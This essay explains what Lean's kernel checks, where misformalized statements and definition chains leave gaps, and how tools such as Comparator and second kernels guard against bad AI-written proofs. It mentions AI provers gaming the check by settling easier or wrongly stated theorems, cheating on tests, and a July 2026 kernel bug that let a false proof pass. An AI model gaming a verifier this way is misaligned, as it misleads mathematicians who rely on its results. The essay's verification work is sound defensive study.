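# How much human checking remains once proofs are machine-checked

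## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language so exact that a machine can check every step of a proof. Computer scientists and mathematicians have built many since the late 1960s, including Automath, Mizar, Isabelle and Coq (now Rocq). Lean, which is also a programming language, is the one mathematicians use most today. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft and persuaded the company to make it open source, as Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

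For most of this history, people wrote formal proofs slowly and by hand. AI systems now write them, and the proofs are often so long that nobody will read them. Whether someone should read them anyway depends on exactly what the machine has checked, and understanding that requires a little knowledge of how Lean works.

### Definitions, statements and proofs

A Lean file contains definitions, which introduce mathematical objects, and theorems, each of which has a statement and a proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, teach newcomers to read statements with the inequality between the geometric and the arithmetic mean. With the names changed, it looks like this:

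```
theorem mean_ineq (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y) :
    √(x * y) ≤ (x + y) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The brackets after the theorem's name introduce two real numbers, x and y, and two hypotheses, that x is not negative and that y is not negative. The conclusion comes after the colon and states that the square root of xy is at most half of x + y. Everything up to the sign `:=` is the *formal statement*, the code that expresses the theorem. The proof belongs after that sign. Here the word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has supplied yet. Lean accepts such a file but issues a warning.

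Each symbol in these lines, including those for real numbers and square roots, refers to a definition elsewhere, which uses further definitions, and so on down to the primitives of the language. A formal statement's *definition chain* is the set of all definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly.

For the inequality above, the chain lies inside Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. By Hales's count in October 2026, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone can build on these, so an author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it without proving it again. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counts 770 contributors but only 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept a contribution. People trust Mathlib's definitions largely because experts read them before accepting them.

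Authors usually write a proof as *tactics*, commands that build it, rather than writing it out in full. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, compares this to a computer game in which the board shows the open goals and the available hypotheses, each tactic is a move, and the game ends when no goal remains. The tactics produce a *proof term*, a complete low-level record of the argument. Lean treats a statement as a type, as a programmer would say 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof as a term of that type. For instance, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof is therefore similar to checking that a function expecting a number receives one.

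Suppose "n is odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some k. A proof that 3 is odd must then supply such a k and evidence that the equation holds. The proof works with k = 1, but when de Moura's demonstration uses k = 2, Lean rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

A small program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each finished proof in Lean. It is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *Lean*, MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026). Tactics, search programs and AI systems are outside the kernel, so a mistake in any of them can waste time, but the kernel will reject a bad proof term.

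A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if it lets a small independent program check its proofs. The principle is older than Lean, and Barendregt and Wiedijk credit it in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* to N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician behind Automath. Finding proofs is hard, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. But checking a proof written out in full is routine, because the checker only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a few logical rules. Even when a proof runs to megabytes, the checker is short enough for a logician to inspect. A sceptic who distrusts that checker can run the proof through another.

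Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the script, which is the list of tactics that a person or a model typed, from the low-level proof object. This matters for AI-written proofs because the checker examines only the object. An ugly, repetitive or incomprehensible script therefore establishes a theorem as well as an elegant one, provided that it produces a valid object. To save memory, some proof assistants perform the steps without storing them, a design that goes back to Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF. A sceptic then has no proof object to check elsewhere and has to trust the kernel.

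Freer and Subramanian compare Lean's arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another verifies it. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, so language models are well suited to it.

The kernel is itself software, and in July Lean (2026) repaired a flaw that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. One safeguard is to use kernels that other people have written independently. A June slide deck from Lean (2026) lists some in Rust and in Lean itself, and notes that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Hales defends the logic that all these kernels implement by pointing to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about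 very large infinite sets. A mathematician who accepts set theory therefore has little reason to object to Lean's foundations.

Every proof also starts from axioms, assumptions that the kernel takes without proof. Mathlib proofs may normally use three, the *standard axioms*:

- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, they are equal, and one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction merges related elements into one, the merged elements are equal. One can construct the integers this way, for example, from pairs of natural numbers (a, b) that stand for a − b, so that (3, 1) and (5, 3) become the same integer, 2.
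- `Classical.choice`: given a proof that a type is not empty, one may take an element of it without specifying which. This allows proofs that something exists without an example of it.

An author can declare further axioms, and Lean does not test whether they are true. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, gives an example in which a false one-line axiom allows a one-line proof that 2 = 5. The placeholder `sorry` also relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows.

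In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those it inherits from other theorems. If `sorryAx` appears, some part of the proof is missing, perhaps several files away. If `Lean.trustCompiler` appears, part of the proof is a calculation by Lean's compiler. This can be thousands of times faster than calculating with the kernel, but it requires trusting a much larger program.

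If the kernel accepts a proof of a theorem, and the proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three, then the formal statement, read according to its definition chain, follows from those axioms. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, says much the same, that a verified proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. These assumptions include any hypotheses in the statement, so a theorem with an extra hypothesis is weaker, but the kernel will still accept its proof.

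### What the check leaves out

That guarantee does not cover the informal claim, the sentence in the paper that people care about. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. A formal statement has *statement fidelity* if, read with its definition chain, it means the same as the informal claim. A statement that Lean accepts as well formed but that lacks statement fidelity is a *misformalization*.

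In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that fails to express the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural first attempt to state this in Lean is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." This compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the two sides are equal when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, so the formal statement is false even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

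*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026), a paper about a tool for reviewing Lean projects, describes another kind of error. An AI tries to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" but omits the annotation specifying which kind of number it means. Lean treats the numerals as natural numbers, whose division discards the remainder, so the AI ends up with the statement 3/2 = 1. That statement is true of Lean's natural-number division and easy to prove.

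Buzzard's misstatement cannot be proved, so the error shows up as soon as someone tries, and a competent prover may well find the counterexample. The division error, by contrast, produces a theorem that the kernel accepts. A successful proof is therefore good evidence against errors that make a statement false, but no evidence against errors that make it true for the wrong reason. This matters more when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. If it can revise the statement and keeps trying until Lean accepts the result, it will discard its false misformalizations and keep the provable ones.

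Errors can also lie deeper in the chain of definitions, even when the statement itself looks perfect. Freer and Subramanian give an example from Mathlib, which contains the familiar rule that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹, with no conditions on x or p. A textbook needs conditions because some of these functions have no derivative at 0, but Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever no derivative exists. When p = ½ and x = 0, for example, the square root curve is vertical, yet the formal rule holds because both sides equal 0 by convention. This design is deliberate and safe for anyone who knows the convention, but a reader who does not know it will take the theorem to claim more than it does.

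Paulson wrote in 2022 that if definitions and statements are wrong, "the proofs mean nothing", but he thought this less of a worry in mathematics than in, say, computer security, because mathematicians formalize definitions that already exist. That was a fair point when people copied textbook definitions into Lean and Mathlib's reviewers read the result. It is less reassuring now because, as Freer and Subramanian observe, research-level projects routinely have to build missing definitions before they can state their target theorem. When an AI builds them, the theorem's statement depends on definitions outside the part of the library that experts have read, sometimes thousands of lines of them.

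### A year of autoformalization

None of this was urgent while formal proofs were scarce. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in the mid-2000s that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week of work to formalize. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres in ordinary space, took some 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. *Autoformalization*, the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by AI, changed the scale within a year. Hales gives these milestones:

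| Date | Who | What the AI formalized |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Math Inc. | The prime number theorem, with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Josef Urban | Large parts of a standard topology textbook: 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | Math Inc. | The sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions: about 500,000 lines, which later pruning cut to about 200,000 |
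| May 2026 | Meta | A large part of 26 mathematics textbooks |
| 4 September 2026 | Anthropic | Fermat's Last Theorem: 13 million lines in 11 days |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Its own new theorem that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up under an external force |

Mathematicians had long accepted textbook topology and Fermat's Last Theorem by the usual means, and the Lean code added further assurance. In the last row, by contrast, OpenAI announced its theorem and the formal proof together, so confidence in the theorem depended much more on the code. In October the company released 722 mathematics papers at once, and by Xena's count around 45% came with some Lean code.

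Ordinary mathematicians have the same tools. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that in February 2026 autoformalizing a paper was far from trivial and the resulting code was very poor. But within a month he and a collaborator had formalized two of their papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen colleagues in his field had verified their own.

The Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Jared Lichtman launched in September, aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Lichtman invites people to imagine the next trillion lines, which would be 400,000 times the size of Mathlib. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, sympathize with the aim but warn that a rushed attempt could do lasting damage. People will not read proofs at that volume. The hope is that once a machine has checked an AI-written proof,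 people will only have to read the statement it proves.

Mathematicians and computer scientists take four positions on that claim. Some largely accept it, and hold that a person who understands the statement can leave the kernel to check even a million-line proof. Lean practitioners such as Buzzard reply that a repository of AI-written code must pass four tests before anyone can call its theorem correct, and that comparing the statement with the paper is only one of them. A third group holds that people must still judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, and that no machine can do this for them. The fourth position comes from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), who argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a valid Lean proof may give no confidence in the argument written in the paper, because the two can be different proofs.

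## The view that people need only read the statement

Brando Miranda, a computer scientist, argues in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) that once a theorem and its proof are in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person has to confirm only that the formal statement expresses the informal theorem. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and beyond most people to audit, while its statement fits on a line. The paper starts from two colleagues' accounts of what happens when AI models write faster than anyone can read. In these accounts, people skim a model's output, trust it and move on, and students feel sure of findings they cannot explain. Miranda has felt the same temptation, but thinks the complaint treats checking as a single job, when in mathematics checking the proof can be separated from checking the statement.

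Miranda presents this as a form of *scalable oversight*, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult to check directly. He thinks the human part still takes effort, because translating mathematics into Lean is hard and a valid proof of the wrong statement is, in his view, worse than no proof. Still, checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, since the reader has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not the proof itself.

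### Why the length of the proof stops mattering

Longer and cleverer arguments are harder to referee, but the statements they prove are no harder to read. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, shows how large this difference can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis*, an attempt to write the argument out in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days later another group published a rewrite whose compact edition has 76,149 lines. A machine check confirmed that it proves the same theorems, so anyone who had already read and understood the statement had nothing new to read.

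A large proof also contains thousands of intermediate lemmas, and nobody has to read their statements either. A badly stated lemma may be useless, but it cannot make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks every use of it. When Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, they wrote the lemma statements and checked one another's. Anthropic reports that people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Definitions need more care, but the only ones that can change what the final theorem means are those its statement relies on, directly or through other definitions.

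People still have to decide what the theorem was supposed to say, which the kernel cannot determine. Miranda considers this the most important thing a researcher does. He does not know whether machines could learn to ask the right question for us, but he suspects that knowing what a human wants may require being human.

He extends the argument well beyond mathematics. He believes most of what people care about, including love, has a mathematical formulation, so much of oversight reduces to asking the right question. He offers no such formulation, so this is more a conviction than an argument, but the claim about theorems does not depend on it. His better evidence is that when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, he did not understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. As more AI-written arguments become too hard for their readers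 to follow, he expects informal expert review to fall behind and formal statements to become more useful.

### Authors who review statements

Some researchers already divide the work this way. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) introduces Lean to specialists in system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements. Mejari, Piga and Forgione wrote their Lean code with help from an AI assistant, Claude Code, then reviewed the statements and compared them with the original results. They advise writing the claim first, with `sorry` in place of the proof and a name for every assumption, so that a reader can compare it symbol by symbol with the textbook. Researchers can then put the effort they save on checking proofs line by line into judging whether the result is significant.

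One of their examples also shows what is left for people to decide. A lemma in Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook explains how to recover random noise after a filter has turned it into a disturbance. The textbook proof changes the order of summation in an infinite double sum, which Lean would not accept without a justification. There is a counterexample. If the disturbance at time t is the current noise minus half the previous noise, v(t) = e(t) − ½e(t − 1), and the noise is e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ, the two terms cancel. Then v(t) is always 0, so the recovery formula returns 0 instead of the noise.

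The lemma can be repaired either by assuming that the noise is bounded, which keeps the conclusion for every case, or by allowing unbounded noise and claiming recovery only with probability one. Lean would accept a proof of either version, so the authors had to choose. They chose the weaker conclusion, which covers the white noise that Ljung had in mind. A reader who skips the proof can still see that choice in the statement.

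The formalization of Carleson's theorem is the best model so far for reviewing a large project like this. Carleson proved in 1966 that a square-integrable periodic function's Fourier series, a sum of simple waves, converges to the function at almost every point. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that proved a far-reaching generalization and derived from it the classical theorem for continuous functions. Fourteen core authors and some minor contributors wrote around 35,600 lines of Lean, almost all without AI.

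The kernel could not check whether their definitions matched the mathematics, so they put the statements of the main theorems, with every definition needed to state them, into one file of 170 lines. A short file like this, without proofs, is called a *statement file*. To check what the project claims, a reader can audit those 170 lines, about one for every 200 in the project. Comparator, a Lean tool, confirms that the project proves exactly what the file states, so the reader does not need to read the rest.

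The count of 170 lines excludes Mathlib, which is treated as the *trusted base*, the code that reviewers assume is correct and do not re-read. About a quarter of the lines are basic definitions that the authors expect to move into Mathlib soon, where Mathlib's reviewers will examine them.

Becker and colleagues also have a test that does not rely on reading, which is that the general theorem implies the classical one. The general theorem needs several new definitions, including one for spaces in which doubling a ball's radius multiplies its size by at most a fixed factor. The classical theorem's statement is easy to check because it needs only one definition from outside Mathlib, the partial sum of a Fourier series. Since the general theorem implies it, the general theorem cannot be empty or hopelessly weak. Becker and colleagues call this "some evidence", which seems right, because a definition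 could be too restrictive and still cover the real line. The classical theorem would still follow, and only someone reading the 170 lines would notice the error.

### Reading the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read in full. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

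The series does not give the function for other values of s, but the function can be extended smoothly (in the sense of complex calculus) in exactly one way to every complex number except 1. It has a pole at s = 1, meaning that its values grow without limit nearby. Bernhard Riemann showed that the points where ζ(s) = 0 control how the primes are distributed. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find and are called trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½.

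Alpöge did not write his own version of this claim. He proved the one already in Mathlib, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. Read from top to bottom, the left column of this table is the complete definition:

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=` | "RiemannHypothesis" is the name of this claim: |
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | for every complex number s, |
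| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is 0 at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and there is no natural number n for which s is −2(n + 1), |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The word `def` names the claim without asserting it. The assertion is in Alpöge's main file, as `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, where `riemannHypothesis` is the name of the proof and `RiemannHypothesis` is the name of the statement. Each underscore in the definition marks a hypothesis left unnamed because nothing later refers to it.

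Whether the line excludes the trivial zeros correctly depends on where the natural numbers start. Lean's start at 0, so n + 1 takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the line excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. If they started at 1, the line would not exclude −2, and the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½. Leaving out the "+ 1" would exclude s = 0 as well, but that would not affect the statement because ζ(0) is −½, not 0.

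The last line contains the fraction 1/2, which would equal 0 under natural-number division. Because the real part of s is a real number, Lean treats the 1 and the 2 as real numbers too, so the fraction equals ½.

A careful reader also checks whether each assumption excludes too much. The Riemann hypothesis itself excludes the trivial zeros, but its usual wording does not mention s = 1. The definition of `riemannZeta` explains why that point is excluded too.

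### One step down the definition chain

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the function. They begin with an integral, Λ₀(s), that makes sense for every complex s, and then set

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The code is slightly more general. It defines a family of functions with an extra real parameter a, and the Riemann zeta function is the member with a = 0. Mathlib's documentation page *Even Hurwitz zeta functions* gives the next definition in the chain:

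```
hurwitzZetaEven a =
  Function.update
    (fun s => completedHurwitzZetaEven a s / s.Gammaℝ)
    0 (if a = 0 then -1 / 2 else 0)
```

The third line is the quotient from the formula for ζ(s), where `Gammaℝ` combines the power of π and the gamma function. `Function.update` replaces a function's value at one point. The formula divides by zero at s = 0, so the code uses `Function.update` to supply the zeta function's value there, −½.

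Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta` is built on kernels, theta functions and the machinery that extends the function beyond the original series. Loeffler and Stoll put the theta function at about 900 lines and the extension, which covers zeta and related functions, at another 3,300. A reader who wants to know whether Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis can skip all of this code. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* lists two theorems about `riemannZeta`: it equals the series when the real part of s is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, and mathematicians define the zeta function as that function. Lean's kernel has checked the proofs of both theorems, so the reader needs to read only their statements.

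Even here, a reader has to watch for a Lean convention. One version of the theorem sums 1/nˢ over all natural numbers, including 0. The term for 0 vanishes because Lean defines 0ˢ as 0 when s is not 0, and 1/0 as 0. Mathlib also has a version with n + 1 in place of n, which avoids this convention.

### What happens at s = 1

A function in Lean must have a value for every input of its type, so `riemannZeta 1` is some complex number even though ζ(1) does not exist. The number is a by-product of the formula for Λ(s), where the term 1/(1 − s) becomes 1/0 at s = 1, which is 0 in Lean. The formula then gives Λ₀(1) − 1, which Loeffler and Stoll worked out to be ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant.

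The formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1. If the accidental value there had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a nontrivial zero with real part 1, and the statement would have been trivially false. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed this problem in a discussion that followed a Twitter post. Finding the value took what Loeffler and Stoll call "a lengthy and quite delicate computation", and they then proved in Lean that it is not 0.

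So the first version was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis after all, but by luck. The clause `s ≠ 1` excludes 1 from the statement, so the value Lean assigns there cannot affect the claim. The clause does not weaken the theorem, because the zeta function of ordinary mathematics has no zero at 1.

Two outsiders found the flaw in a single line, which supports the view that reading statements works. The episode also shows that people who know a function well enough to build it can overlook such a flaw. Loeffler and Stoll warned in 2025 that an AI system might exploit such an oversight to settle a much easier statement, and that mathematicians might then believe it had settled the real conjecture.

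### The conditions the view needs

The Riemann hypothesis suits this view unusually well. The statement is one sentence long, and its only specialized term comes from Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint announcement certifying Alpöge's proof, could cite a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The corrected statement was also in print more than a year before the proof, so Claude could not have changed it to something easier to prove.

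Many theorems need definitions that Mathlib does not have, so even a short sentence in a paper can take a lot of work to formalize. Buzzard (2025) recalls that Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize one of his results. Fewer than ten lines reduced the result to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects. The community formalized the eight-page proof of that statement in six months, but those few lines took over a year, partly because they mentioned Ext groups, which Mathlib had not defined. Buzzard has always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions. If an AI writes them, the reader must check them as well as the theorem's statement.

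The reader must also know both Lean and the subject. Buzzard thinks any mathematician competent in Lean would notice that the two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zeros. Reading the Lean statement of the classical Carleson theorem takes more knowledge. Its hypotheses look almost like English, but only someone who knows how Mathlib expresses limits can tell that `Tendsto (partialFourierSum · f x) atTop (nhds (f x))` in its conclusion means that the partial sums converge to f(x).

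Sometimes a reader can't tell from the notation that a formal statement is false. The Riemann hypothesis has an extended version about Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for other number systems, and one might try to state it by replacing `riemannZeta` with Mathlib's `dedekindZeta`. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of conjectures stated in Lean, deliberately omits the extended version. Mathlib defines `dedekindZeta` only by its series, without the extension to other complex numbers, and Lean assigns the value 0 to any series that does not converge. The new statement is therefore false, because the function is "zero" at s = ¼, among many other places.

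## The view of Lean practitioners that four tests come first

People who have worked with Lean for years tend to be warier of the phrase "checked in Lean". In his November 2026 post on Xena, Buzzard rejects two opposite ways of taking it. One is that any paper with Lean code must be correct. The other is that the code means very little, because the kernel has had bugs and AI systems cheat on tests. Buzzard thinks Lean code carries real evidence, but that when an AI wrote it, somebody has to answer four questions first:

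1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that very statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

A person has to answer the first question because it is about meaning, but programs do most of the checking for the other three. Buzzard and Miranda therefore largely agree about what a mathematician needs to read, but Miranda assumes that the kernel checks the proof. Buzzard asks whether somebody has run the kernel on all the code and against the right statement. For many papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had done this systematically a month later, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

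### Lean code for a different theorem

Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code among OpenAI's 722 papers. For about 38 of these, or one in eight, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

His example is Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. It concerns local rings, which algebraists use to study a geometric shape near a single point. Each ring has a multiplicity, a whole number that roughly measures how badly the shape behaves at that point. Lech conjectured that a well-behaved ("flat") extension to another local ring never lowers the multiplicity. In one of its papers, OpenAI claims to prove this in full generality, but the main theorem in the paper's Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in its own right. But it is not Lech's conjecture, so the kernel check does not settle whether the paper's proof of the conjecture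 is correct.

OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorems, so nobody cheated, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were unfinished. But a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side may wrongly assume that they make the same claim. A Lean expert can usually catch this mistake quickly by reading both. It is harder to catch when a statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, as Buzzard found with recent formal statements of the Hodge conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups.

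Three of the 722 papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three cases are too few to show that the lack of code mattered, but a kernel catches this kind of error if the code covers the theorem in question.

The mismatch also occurs outside OpenAI. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files prove.

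### Getting the code to compile

The kernel checks a project's proofs only when Lean compiles the code, so no theorem has been checked until compilation finishes without errors. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, complained in December 2025 that proofs by cranks and AI systems often don't even compile.

A successful build isn't quite enough either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, requires the build to include the file containing the main theorem. Otherwise, the build can succeed without Lean checking that proof. The result can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, although nothing was wrong with the mathematics.

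For very large proofs, the obstacle to compiling is hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing it. He put the code in an isolated environment (a sandbox), because compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs and a malicious one could delete his files. His computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

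The build succeeded on that machine. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, although the code is only about five times as long. He then ran Comparator, which also passed. He was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so he learned essentially nothing new about the mathematics, but he did learn what autoformalization could now do.

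Buzzard could run this test only because the company whose work he was checking lent him the computer. Some projects are already far larger. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes figures for a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis for zeros with imaginary part up to 100 million. The library has 240 million lines, and few outsiders could repeat the build, which took more than 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on a single processor core.

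### Comparing the proof with a statement file

A successful build shows that Lean accepted some theorem under the expected name. But a large project can contain its own definitions and notation, so a line that looks exactly like the intended statement may mean something else.

Rute (2025) raised this problem in *Checking large AI generated projects*, after Math Inc.'s AI system proved a strong form of the prime number theorem. The common answer at the time was to check that the project compiled, used only the standard axioms and passed a second run through the kernel. Rute thought this avoided harder questions, such as whether the statement was correct and how anyone would know. He proposed tracing the main theorem back through its definitions and copying only the theorem and those definitions into a small project, with `sorry` in place of every proof. A person would inspect the small project,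 and programs would check the full one and compare the two.

Comparator automates the comparison. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built it for a series of mathematics competitions between AI systems, where entrants have every reason to look for shortcuts. The inequality between the geometric and the arithmetic mean shows how it works. The theorem `mean_ineq`, with `sorry` where the proof should be, is already a statement file. Somebody trustworthy writes it or reads it. The person or AI system claiming a proof then supplies a second file, in which the same theorem has a real proof. A short configuration file names the theorem and the axioms that the proof may use:

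```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["mean_ineq"],
  "permitted_axioms":
    ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, sets out what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the statement file in a sandbox and exports the result. The export is a plain record of definitions, statements and proof terms, which cannot run as a program.
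2. It builds and exports the submitted proof in the same way.
3. It compares the two exports. Every definition that the statement uses must be the same in both, including those for the real numbers, the square root and the symbol ≤, and everything beneath them.
4. It lists the axioms that the submitted proof uses and fails the proof if any of them is not on the permitted list.
5. It replays the submitted proof, which means that it hands all the exported definitions and proof terms to the kernel again, away from the project's own code. The last line of the configuration file adds a replay through nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in the language Rust.

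If all the steps succeed, the submission proves exactly what the statement file states, provided that the sandbox works, at least one of the kernels is correct, and the user can trust the statement file and everything it imports. For Lech's conjecture, a statement file containing Corollary 5.4 would pass without bringing the conjecture any closer to a checked proof.

Some problems require the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof, such as finding a number greater than 37 or determining whether a conjecture is true. Comparator can confirm that the answer has the right type and that the proof about it is valid, but not that the answer is informative. For example, a solver asked whether a conjecture is true might give an answer that just repeats the conjecture. Lean's developers therefore require a further check of such solutions, possibly by a person.

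How many of these precautions are needed depends on how much one trusts the proof's author. Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and they class AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. In an earlier edition of the manual, they thought Comparator necessary only in high-risk situations, such as competitions with large rewards. In the current edition, they recommend it whenever a proof might be malicious, which by their definition now includes most large AI-written projects.

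### The kernel bug of July 2026

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Buzzard's last question as whether the proof relies on a bug in Lean's kernel. In July 2026, one proof relied on such a bug.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` but was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel omitted a check when it processed certain complicated type definitions. A program could therefore get it to accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter example, and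 Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

An honest author was unlikely to hit the bug, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary code catches the error before it reaches the kernel. But Comparator relies on the kernel for its final verdict, so it would not have stopped a malicious author, as Lean's developers acknowledged in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

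A second kernel is the obvious defence, but in this case the second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but it had an unrelated flaw, and the false proof depended on both flaws. The version of nanoda used was a week old, and a newer one already contained a fix.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers were not worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using memory to store proof objects to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He also criticized designs that store proof objects for putting too much into the kernel. He did not claim that Isabelle, the system he prefers, was immune to kernel bugs, since it has had them too.

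De Moura drew the opposite lesson. Because the false proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs to get through, he concluded that people should keep using a second kernel and keep it up to date. His postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, also contains a better answer to Paulson's complaint. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. None of these came from a proof that somebody had put forward as genuine, so Paulson's observation about past practice may still stand, but they show that a second kernel can reject what the first one wrongly accepted.

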